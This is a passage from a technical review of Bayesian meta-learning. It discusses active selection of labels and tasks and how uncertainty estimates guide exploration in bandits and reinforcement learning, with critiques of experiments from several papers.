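Kim and colleagues interpret the growing lead as evidence that the chosen images were informative. But by the end each method had labelled its entire pool, so selection could affect the final gap only through the order of labelling. The rest of that gap must come from how well the two methods learn from 25 images. Like the PLATIPUS test, the experiment did not include a run of the same model with random selection. The benchmark also suited the entropy rule, since each photograph has one definite label. Scans on which specialists disagree would be a harder test.

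### Random and representative choices

*Exploring Active Learning in Meta-Learning* (Bae, Wang and Sutherland, 2023) compared active selection with random selection, which the early papers had not done. It covered several kinds of meta-learner, including prototypical networks, MAML variants and neural processes. Earlier evidence had been discouraging. Some researchers had found that more diverse context sets helped little, while others had found that deliberately choosing bad context examples could greatly change accuracy. Choosing those bad examples required knowing all the labels, so the result showed only that the choice can matter.

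Bae and colleagues found that choosing context sets for new tasks after meta-training could help substantially, but choosing them during meta-training did not significantly help the final predictor under any rule they tried.

Standard one-shot benchmarks avoid much of the difficulty by giving the model exactly one image per class, which nobody can guarantee when choosing from an unlabelled pool. If a radiologist labels five random images from a large pool with five equally common classes, the chance of getting one from each class is 3.8%. On average, the five images cover 3.4 classes, and the classifier has no example of the others.

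Uncertainty is a poor guide at this stage. With no labels, there is no adapted model whose uncertainty could rank the pool. With only a few, the model is still poor, so its uncertainty may point to the wrong examples. Bae and colleagues mostly used the entropy rule to choose all the examples at once, so it could also pick several near-duplicates, although more frequent retraining gave broadly similar results.

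Their own rule does not use the model's uncertainty. For a budget of k labels, it fits a mixture of k Gaussians to the features that the meta-learned network computes for the unlabelled examples, then labels the example closest to the centre of each Gaussian. This spreads the labels over the pool and tends to find every class if the features separate the classes. The rule consistently outperformed the entropy rule and more complicated methods on few-shot image classification, on images from a different collection and on regression.

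This is the strongest evidence against relying on uncertainty to choose the first few labels. The question remains open for Bayesian meta-learners, because the uncertainty rules in the main comparison used only a single model's predictions. Mutual information computed from a posterior over φ might do better, particularly after the first few labels. Comparing it with the Gaussian-mixture rule on the same meta-learner would show whether it does.

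### Choosing which tasks to collect

A meta-learner can also run short of tasks. Each training task for a robot arm may mean fitting a different payload and wearing out the joints. Kaddour, Sæmundsson and Deisenroth (2020), in *Probabilistic Active Meta-Learning*, let the model choose the next task. Their model represents each task i by a short latent vector h, with a Gaussian posterior qᵢ(h), and learns how h relates to a description of the task, such as the length of a pendulum. Each candidate task gets the score

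u(h) = −log [ (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(h) ]

where the sum runs over the N tasks collected so far. The score is high for a candidate that lies far from all of them. Suppose h is a single number and the two existing tasks have posteriors centred on 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A candidate at 0.5 scores 0.7, and one at 3 scores 8.9.

Because h has to explain how the robot moves, distance in this space should reflect real differences in behaviour, which distance between raw descriptions may not. But the score measures how novel a task is, not how much training on it would improve the model. The score can also mislead when the model is very uncertain about a task, because the task's wide posterior makes distant candidates look familiar even though the model has little information about that region.

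Kaddour and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems of carts and pendulums. The model started with three or four tasks, added 15 more and then predicted the motion in 100 test tasks, with 10 repetitions. The baselines were uniform random choice and Latin hypercube sampling, a standard design that spreads points evenly along each parameter. Active choice gave clearly lower prediction errors and negative log-likelihood on all three systems.

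The saving was clearest in a test where the description gave the pendulum's length but not its mass. One actively chosen task reduced the error about as much as five tasks chosen by the baselines. In one run, the first eight choices all had lengths between 0.41 and 0.58 metres. Kaddour and colleagues explain that a short pendulum makes the effect of the mass more visible, so the method could explore the hidden mass by repeating similar lengths. In another test, they added an irrelevant number to the description, and the method learned to keep it nearly constant. The method also beat random choice when the only description was a picture of the cart and pole.

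Mutual information is a more principled score for choosing tasks. *Bayesian Active Meta-Learning for Black-Box Optimization* (2021) applies the entropy split to the meta-parameters θ. It averages over φ and picks the task for which predictions differ most across plausible values of θ, which is not necessarily the task with the most uncertain outcome. This requires a posterior over θ, which most methods in the MAML family lack.

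Cohen, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Active Meta-Learning for Reliable and Efficient AI-Based Demodulation*, apply task selection to radio. A receiver has to recover the transmitted symbols from a distorted signal. The distortion changes from one block of symbols (a frame) to the next, so each frame is a task, and a few symbols known in advance, called pilots, are its context set. An engineer can simulate any distortion, and the aim is to simulate as few as possible. After three random frames, the method repeats these steps:

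1. Find the receiver weights φ that are most surprising, using Kaddour and colleagues' score on the posteriors of earlier frames.
2. Find the distortion for which those weights would work best.
3. Simulate a frame with that distortion, add it to the training data and train again.

Over 100 repetitions, the active method reached low errors with fewer frames than choosing distortions at random. Cohen and colleagues plot the saving and describe it only as "far fewer" frames. The receiver had only two weights, so the method could search them thoroughly, and the comparison did not include evenly spaced distortions. They trained their larger receiver, a neural network for demodulation, on randomly drawn frames. They also tried Kaddour and colleagues' full approach and found it ineffective for their problem, apparently because its extra learned distribution overfitted. They had a simulator, so they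 could do without that distribution.

### Learned selection rules

All of these rules compute a score from a posterior and assume that the score is a good proxy for how useful the label will be. An alternative is to learn from past tasks which choices reduced the error.

*Meta-active Learning in Probabilistically-Safe Optimization* (Schrum, Connolly and colleagues, 2020) trains a recurrent network to predict, from the history of trials, how much each possible action will improve the model. The intended application is deep brain stimulation, where surgeons tune the electrical pulses of a brain implant for each patient and a wrong setting can trigger a seizure. Training uses reinforcement learning on many simulated systems, and the reward is the percentage by which the error falls. An optimiser then weighs the predicted improvement against the probability of ending in a safe state. The method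 still needs an uncertainty estimate for safety, and gets it by refitting the model to resampled data.

For the brain stimulation test, Schrum and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to measurements from each of six rats and used it as a simulated brain. In the other test, the method had to learn how a simulated aircraft flew after being damaged.

| Test | Compared with | Extra reduction in error per action |
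|---|---|---|
| Brain stimulation | Bayesian optimisation | 58% |
| Brain stimulation | Bayesian optimisation with a meta-learned prior | 87% |
| Damaged aircraft | Largest epistemic uncertainty | 49% |
| Damaged aircraft | Most different from earlier data | 46% |
| Damaged aircraft | An earlier learned rule | 46% |

With safety constraints, the simulated rats avoided seizures with 97% probability but lost 15% of the improvement. The aircraft returned to safe flight with 87% probability, compared with 99.9% when safety was the only goal, which is a poor tradeoff for a real aircraft.

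The 49% figure is the most relevant here, but it doesn't show that a learned rule beats a Bayesian meta-learner's uncertainty. The learned rule had trained on many damaged aircraft, while the uncertainty baseline was a general-purpose rule without that training. Schrum and colleagues left MAML out of the comparison because it does not choose its own data. Six rats are also a very small family of tasks. Schrum and colleagues acknowledge that the learned rule inherits any bias in its training data.

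*ALINE* brings the two approaches back together. Its transformer takes in the data collected so far and, in one pass, outputs an approximate posterior q over the parameters φ, predictions for the targets, and the next input to query. It is trained on simulated tasks, where the true φ is known. The reward for each query is the increase in log q(φ), the log probability of the true parameters under q.

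In the straight-line example, suppose the true slope is 2 and, to keep the numbers simple, the second label contains no error. With exact posteriors, a label at x = 3 gives a reward of 1.14, and a second label at x = 1 gives 0.34. An overconfident posterior reduces the reward because it assigns the true slope a low probability on average. The variance rule can't detect an error in the model's spread because it depends only on the model.

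Huang and colleagues prove that the total reward, plus a constant, is a lower bound on the information that the whole sequence of queries provides. The gap is the average KL divergence between the true posterior and q, so a more accurate posterior gives the query policy a better training signal. Training on the whole sequence also lets the network make a query that is useful only in combination with later ones, which a rule that evaluates only the next query would miss. The user can also specify which parameters or predictions matter, so the network need not use queries on the irrelevant slope in the earlier example.

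Huang and colleagues report accurate inference and efficient queries on regression problems, standard experimental-design benchmarks and a model of human perception. All of these use a known family of simulated tasks. For a task outside that family, both the posterior and the query policy may be wrong, and the data the policy collects may not reveal the mistake.

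## Do the uncertainty estimates help an agent explore?

In active learning, an informative label costs the same as a useless one. An agent that learns by trial and error, however, gives up reward whenever it tries an action to learn more instead of taking the best one it knows. Its uncertainty estimate has to show when learning is worth that loss.

The simplest problem of this kind is a bandit. The agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and each arm gives a random reward with its own unknown average. Performance is usually measured by regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm.

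### Thompson sampling and the eleventh arm

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, turns a posterior into a way of exploring. At each step the agent does the following:

1. Draw one φ from the posterior.
2. Take the action that would be best if that φ were true.
3. Observe the reward and update the posterior.

Thompson sampling chooses each arm with the probability that the arm is the best one, so it explores less as the posterior narrows. It only needs posterior samples, which PLATIPUS, Bayesian MAML and latent neural processes can all supply.

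Suppose arm A is known to always give a reward of 1, and the agent's posterior for the average reward of arm B is N(0, 1). Thompson sampling then tries B on 16% of pulls. If an overconfident model gives a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 1, the agent tries B only about once in 2,300 pulls, and it can't correct the mistake without new data on B. Confusing noise with epistemic uncertainty causes too much exploration instead. Suppose B's average reward is known to be exactly 0, but single rewards have a standard deviation of 1. An agent that samples a reward instead of an average keeps choosing B on 16% of pulls, although it has nothing left to learn.

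Even with an exact posterior, Thompson sampling can explore inefficiently. Suppose one of ten arms gives a reward of 1, the other nine give nothing, and an eleventh gives no reward but reveals which arm does. Thompson sampling picks one of the ten possibilities at random, pulls that arm, and repeats with the remaining possibilities until it finds the reward. The number of unrewarded pulls is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 and averages 4.5. Thompson sampling never pulls the eleventh arm because that arm is not the best one in any possible task.

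A Bayes-optimal agent instead chooses actions that maximise the total expected reward over all remaining pulls, including the later reward it gains from what it learns. With one pull left it guesses, but with two or more it pulls the eleventh arm first, so only one of its pulls is unrewarded. With exactly two pulls, it earns 1 on average, compared with 0.3 for Thompson sampling. Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) note in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* that Thompson sampling ignores both informative actions that cannot be the best and the amount of time left.

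Bayes-optimal behaviour is hard to compute. With ten arms, rewards of 0 or 1, and 20 pulls, there are 20²⁰ possible histories, about 10²⁶. Most practical methods therefore use Thompson sampling or learn an approximation to the optimal policy.

### Approximate posteriors in use

Riquelme and colleagues built their benchmark to test how Thompson sampling performs when the posterior is only approximate. They used contextual bandits, in which the agent sees features before each choice, such as the measurements of a mushroom it may eat or leave. None of the methods was meta-trained, so each began every problem from scratch.

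The table gives regret as a percentage of random choice's regret, averaged over 50 runs. The average rank covers the whole suite of problems, and random choice had a rank of 51. The settings for all the versions shown were tuned on a separate dataset.

| Method | Average rank | Mushroom | Covertype (forest types) | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with a Bayesian last layer | 17.4 | 2.4 | 27.6 | 10.0 |
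| Bayesian linear regression, no network | 18.1 | 2.6 | 33.9 | 5.3 |
| Ensemble of networks | 22.9 | 3.9 | 25.5 | 10.9 |
| Network with occasional random actions | 23.2 | 3.1 | 28.1 | 7.9 |
| Network that always takes its best guess | 30.7 | 3.3 | 28.3 | 12.8 |
| Independent Gaussian on every weight | 34.4 | 4.1 | 38.5 | 13.8 |
| Related method (α-divergence) | 44.3 | 53.9 | 60.1 | 70.2 |

The two best methods in the table compute an exact posterior for a simple model. The Bayesian last layer works like ALPaCA's but uses ordinary training instead of meta-training. The two methods that put a distribution on every weight did worse than a network with no uncertainty estimate. Riquelme and colleagues attribute this mainly to unfinished optimisation, since the agent has to act after a limited number of training steps, when the variances are still far from their final values. They checked this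 on a linear model, where the best independent Gaussian has an exact formula, and found that the number of training steps mattered far more than the difference between that Gaussian and the true posterior.

The MAML family could have the same problem, since its spread also depends on a few gradient steps. But it may be milder there because meta-training tunes the starting point for exactly that number of steps.

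The benchmark also shows that underestimating variance can do less harm than overestimating it. Suppose the data determine the sum of two weights fairly well but not their difference, so that each weight has a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.9. The sum then has a true variance of 0.2. An approximation that keeps both variances at 1 but drops the correlation gives the sum a variance of 2, so the agent keeps acting on models that the data have already ruled out. The best independent Gaussian under the variational objective gives each weight a variance of 0.19 and the sum a variance of 0.38. In a simulation with 20 arms, Riquelme and colleagues found that this narrower approximation had lower regret than the exact posterior, while the wide one did badly as the number of weights grew.

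Tests on a fixed dataset can miss such failures. An agent stuck on one mediocre arm collects plenty of data about it, and its approximate posterior may eventually closely match the correct posterior for those data, but by then the regret is already large. Good calibration on data the agent didn't collect is therefore only weak evidence that it will explore well.

### Neural processes on the wheel

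Some of the benchmark's real-data problems don't require much exploration, so Riquelme and colleagues designed the wheel bandit, in which a parameter δ sets how much is needed. Each context is a random point in a disc of radius 1. Arm 1 always gives a reward of about 1.2, and the other four arms usually give about 1.0. But when the point is further than δ from the centre, one of those four, depending on the quadrant, gives about 50. With δ = 0.99, only 2% of points are that far out, so an agent that settles on arm 1 too early rarely discovers the large rewards. An agent that always chose arm 1 would have 104% of the regret of one that chose at random.

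The 2018 paper that introduced latent neural processes tested them on this problem with Thompson sampling. It also tested MAML, and trained both methods beforehand on wheels with random values of δ. The table gives cumulative regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random, averaged over 100 trials. The last row is calculated for a fixed rule that never learns.

| Method | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 |
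|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural process | 1.6 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 22.1 |
| MAML | 3.0 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 22.9 |
| Network with a Bayesian last layer, no meta-training | 1.0 | 4.7 | 9.6 | 49.6 |
| Always pull the quadrant's own arm | 0.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 20.9 |

This experiment is a poor test of exploration, despite the neural process's apparent success. Only δ changed between tasks, so meta-training reveals which arm belongs to which quadrant, and that was the hard thing to discover. After that, pulling the quadrant's arm loses 0.2 in reward if the point is inside the circle and gains almost 49 if it is outside. The fixed rule of always pulling that arm would have had lower regret than both meta-learners at every value of δ. MAML, which has no posterior, came close to the neural process when exploration should have mattered most. The experiment does show that knowledge from related tasks can replace a great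 deal of exploration.

### Searching for the best input

Bayesian optimisation is a similar problem with a continuous choice. The agent looks for the lowest point of a function that takes a lot of time or resources to evaluate, using a fast surrogate model that predicts the function and its uncertainty. In Thompson sampling with a latent neural process, the agent draws the latent variable z once, decodes a whole curve, and evaluates the true function at that curve's minimum. Curves sampled from a conditional neural process are jagged, so their minima would mostly reflect noise.

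In the 2018 experiments, neural processes needed 26% as many evaluations as random search to reach the minimum of curves drawn from a Gaussian process. The ideal model, a Gaussian process with the correct kernel, needed 14%. The neural processes took almost twice as many steps as this model, probably because their sampled curves were noisier.

Galashov, Schwarz and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning surrogate models for sequential decision making*, tried the method on harder problems. In one, the neural process searched for start and goal positions where a trained maze-running agent earned the least reward. Each map had 1,620 combinations of the two. The neural process learned from 12 agents and then had to find the failures of four others on new maps. It got close to the worst case after trying about 5% of the combinations, and it did better than Gaussian processes, three Bayesian neural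 methods and random search. The rival methods received the features that the neural process had learned, which made the comparison fairer. But Galashov and colleagues did not test the neural process with a rule that always tried the combination with the lowest average prediction, so it is unclear how much the random draws helped.

Their film recommendation test did include such a control. Each user is a task, and the context set contains the films the user has already rated. One version of the neural process received ratings of randomly chosen films, while the other chose, one at a time, the film whose rating should most reduce the predicted variance for the remaining films. The table gives the root-mean-square error on new users.

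| Share of the user's ratings in the context set | MAML, random | Neural process, random | Neural process, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.959 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| 50% | 0.944 | 0.915 | 0.875 |
| 80% | 0.930 | 0.905 | 0.806 |

Choosing which films to have rated made no difference with 20% of the ratings and lowered the error by 11% with 80%. A method meant to learn quickly from few ratings should help most when there are few. One possible reason for the result is that the rule tends to select the films whose ratings are hardest to predict. If Galashov and colleagues measured the error on the remaining ratings, choosing the films also made the test easier, and more so as fewer ratings remained.

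Their third test used a neural process as a simulator for a cart that balances a pole, with cart and pole masses that varied between tasks. The agent practised in the simulator and learned to control the real system in 10 to 15 episodes. The uncertainty did not guide exploration here either, and the pretraining data came from a random walk.

### Learning the prior while acting

These neural processes learned their prior before they had to act. *Meta-Thompson Sampling* (Kveton, Konobeev and colleagues, 2021) instead studies an agent that learns the prior from the same pulls that earn its reward. For example, a recommender system meets one new user after another and learns what users tend to like. The algorithm keeps a distribution over possible priors. For each task, it draws one prior, runs ordinary Thompson sampling with it, and then updates the distribution using the results of the whole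 task.

Suppose each task has two arms, one of which pays 1 and the other nothing. An agent using Thompson sampling knows that the same arm pays in 90% of tasks, but not which arm. Its first pull in the first task fails half the time. If arm 1 pays in that task, the probability that arm 1 is the usual winner rises to 90%, and the chance of a failed first pull in the next task falls to about 30%. As the agent becomes sure of the prior, this chance falls toward 18%. Always starting with the usual winner would fail in only 10% of tasks, so part of the loss comes from Thompson sampling and not from ignorance of the prior.

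Kveton and colleagues report that in synthetic experiments the method adapted quickly and ended with regret comparable to that of an agent who knew the prior. They also prove that the extra regret per task goes to zero as the number of tasks m grows, with a bound proportional to Kn²/√m for K arms and n pulls per task. With ten arms and 200 pulls, ignoring constants, it would take about four million tasks for the bound to fall below one unit of reward per pull. They call their analysis conservative because it uses only one pull of each arm per task.

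Drawing a single prior can make the agent overconfident in a wrong guess. Suppose an arm's average reward varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the agent knows the centre of that distribution only to within a standard deviation of 1. If the agent draws a centre that is off by 1, it starts the task with that error and a standard deviation of only 0.5. *No Regrets for Learning the Prior in Bandits* (2021) instead averages over the possible centres, which raises the starting standard deviation to 1.12. This is the fully Bayesian treatment of θ that most few-shot methods leave out. *Modified Meta-Thompson Sampling for Linear Bandits and Its Bayes Regret Analysis* (2024) centres each task's prior on the current best estimate instead of drawing a centre.

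### Robots that run forwards or backwards

In full reinforcement learning, actions also change the agent's situation, so a bad exploratory move can have consequences many steps later. Bayesian MAML was one of the first Bayesian meta-learners with results in this setting. Kim and colleagues made each copy of the weights a policy, a network that chooses the robot's actions. In the Stein update, they replaced the log posterior with the expected reward plus a bonus for variety among the policies.

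Bayesian MAML earned more reward overall than ensembles of independent MAML agents in tests on two simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" and a "cheetah". The margin was wide on tasks where the robot had to run as fast as possible either forwards or backwards, and slight on tasks where it had to reach a target speed.

Kim and colleagues conclude that their method learns to explore better. They reason that continued searching helps in the direction task, where a robot can always gain by running faster, but not in the speed task, where it gains nothing beyond the target speed. That is plausible, but they measured only reward. The direction family contains just two tasks, and a short run would normally be enough to tell them apart. Most of the remaining difference in reward would then come from how well each policy learns to run, and variety among the copies may help with that for reasons unrelated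 to uncertainty about the task. The researcher also sets the size of the variety bonus, and it doesn't depend on how much the robot has learned about its task, which a posterior should reflect.

### One guess or the whole belief

Other methods infer the task explicitly. PEARL and VariBAD both use an encoder to compress the agent's experience into a distribution over a latent variable z, as a latent neural process does. *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Ada and Ugur, 2024) groups them together because both train this encoder on a variational bound. PEARL samples one z and gives it to the policy, which acts as if z described the task. VariBAD instead gives the policy the distribution itself, along with the current state, and updates the distribution after every step with a recurrent network.

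In the eleven-arm problem, PEARL uses Thompson sampling, so its agent tries the first ten arms one after another. A VariBAD agent can learn that when the distribution is wide, pulling the eleventh arm leads to more reward later. It may not learn this, because during training it may never happen to pull that arm and then collect the reward it makes possible.

Poor calibration also affects the two designs differently. If the distribution over z always has half the correct standard deviation, a Thompson sampler explores too little in every task. A policy trained with that distribution as an input, like VariBAD's, can learn to account for the error and behave correctly. Its belief must carry the right information but need not be calibrated. This correction works only on tasks similar to those in training.

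Ada and Ugur use a conditional neural process to model how the robot moves. The model adapts to a new task from one test run, compared with 25 in earlier work, and the agent then practises on simulated runs. As in the cart-and-pole test, the agent does not use the uncertainty estimate to choose which actions to try.

### Reading uncertainty from an ordinary agent

Many agents feed their experience into a recurrent network, whose hidden state serves as a point estimate of the task. *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2025) adds a distribution to such an agent, even after training has finished. It uses the Laplace approximation, as LLAMA does, but over the hidden state, which has far fewer numbers than the weights. The Gaussian is centred on the hidden state. Its precision is a sum over past observations, in which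 an observation counts for more if the network's output there is more sensitive to the hidden state.

As evidence accumulates, a correct posterior should narrow, and each new observation should change it less. de Vries and colleagues found that the ordinary recurrent agent's posterior narrowed steadily while the KL divergence between consecutive posteriors kept growing. This can happen because the same shift in the mean produces a larger divergence when the posterior is narrower. If a Gaussian's mean moves by 0.5 at every step, the divergence is 0.125 when its standard deviation is 1 and 12.5 when it is 0.1. The agent's estimate was becoming more certain without converging, which they describe as overconfidence.

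The narrowing is weaker evidence than the failure to settle. The method adds a non-negative term for each observation, so its confidence tends to grow over time whatever the network has learned. Only the version that accumulates these terms showed the pattern. Another version gave a nearly constant spread after training, as did a variational method attached to the finished agent.

On a five-armed bandit and a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal, the Laplace version roughly matched or exceeded the standard variational network's reward, with fewer parameters to learn. But the plain recurrent network, which reports no uncertainty, earned the most, trained fastest and had the least noisy results. All the Bayesian versions were erratic on the bandit, and in about half of the runs their regret kept growing in proportion to the number of pulls, which means they never settled on the best arm. The method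 is therefore useful for inspecting an agent, but de Vries and colleagues leave using the estimates to improve exploration for later work.

### Exploring without reporting uncertainty

The plain network's success raises the question of whether an agent needs explicit uncertainty at all. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) trains a decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) to predict only the best action. The training is similar to that of a prior-data fitted network. The context is a set of interactions with a simulated task, such as random pulls and their rewards, and the label is the task's best action, which the simulator can supply.

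The transformer minimizes its log loss by giving each action its posterior probability of being the best, for the same reason that the coin network predicts 2/3. An agent that samples from these probabilities performs Thompson sampling, although its training never rewarded exploration and its output contains no distribution over φ. It also has Thompson sampling's weakness, because the eleventh arm is never the correct label. The transformer therefore learns to give that arm a probability of zero, and the agent makes 4.5 unrewarded pulls on average. A recurrent agent that trains on total reward, like VariBAD, doesn't have this built-in limit.

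Lee and colleagues found that DPT explored five-armed bandits about as well as standard hand-designed algorithms. Given a fixed dataset, it matched Thompson sampling and beat a rule that picks the arm with the highest average reward so far. Its advantage over hand-designed methods may come partly from its prior, since the simulator drew the arms' averages uniformly between 0 and 1, while the Thompson sampler assumed a Gaussian prior. On bandits whose rewards depended linearly on hidden features of the arms, DPT matched an algorithm designed for that structure, even though DPT wasn't given the features.

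The theory assumes a sufficiently flexible network and unlimited training data. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether trained networks behave as it predicts. They derived two conditions that any posterior sampler must meet:

- **Only the evidence matters.** If arms pay 0 or 1, the choice should depend only on how often each arm has paid and failed. Shuffling the order of past pulls must leave the action probabilities unchanged.
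- **No drift.** If the agent continues the history with its own simulated actions and rewards, its action probabilities must stay the same on average. This is the martingale property from the tabular networks.

DPT can't simulate rewards, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that also predict them. One still learns from the best action, and the other learns to continue the histories of an expert such as a Thompson sampler. All three networks failed the first condition on every type of bandit and every context length, and the two variants also failed the second. Forcing the network to ignore the order of the pulls did not remove the violations.

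The failures occurred even when the networks' rewards closely tracked those of Thompson sampling, so good exploration doesn't prove that a network's posterior is correct. A failure also doesn't prove that a network explores badly, because Chen and colleagues test whether the average difference in probability is exactly zero. With enough simulated histories, such a test rejects a network whose probabilities are off by a thousandth, which would hardly affect its choices.

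An explicit posterior seems optional if an agent faces only tasks like those in training and its designer cares only about reward. It becomes necessary when someone wants to use the uncertainty for a purpose that training did not include. Safe Bayesian optimisation, for example, needs an interval for the constraint before it can rule out a setting, and action probabilities don't provide one.

The probabilities also don't always show whether exploration is worthwhile. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.5, and the posterior for arm B's average reward is centred on 0.5. B has a 50% chance of being the better arm whether the posterior's standard deviation is 0.001 or 0.3, so DPT's ideal output is the same in both cases. Learning B's true average would raise the expected reward of each later pull by 0.0004 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. An engineer who has to pay for each trial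 would explore only in the second case, but needs the posterior to distinguish the two.
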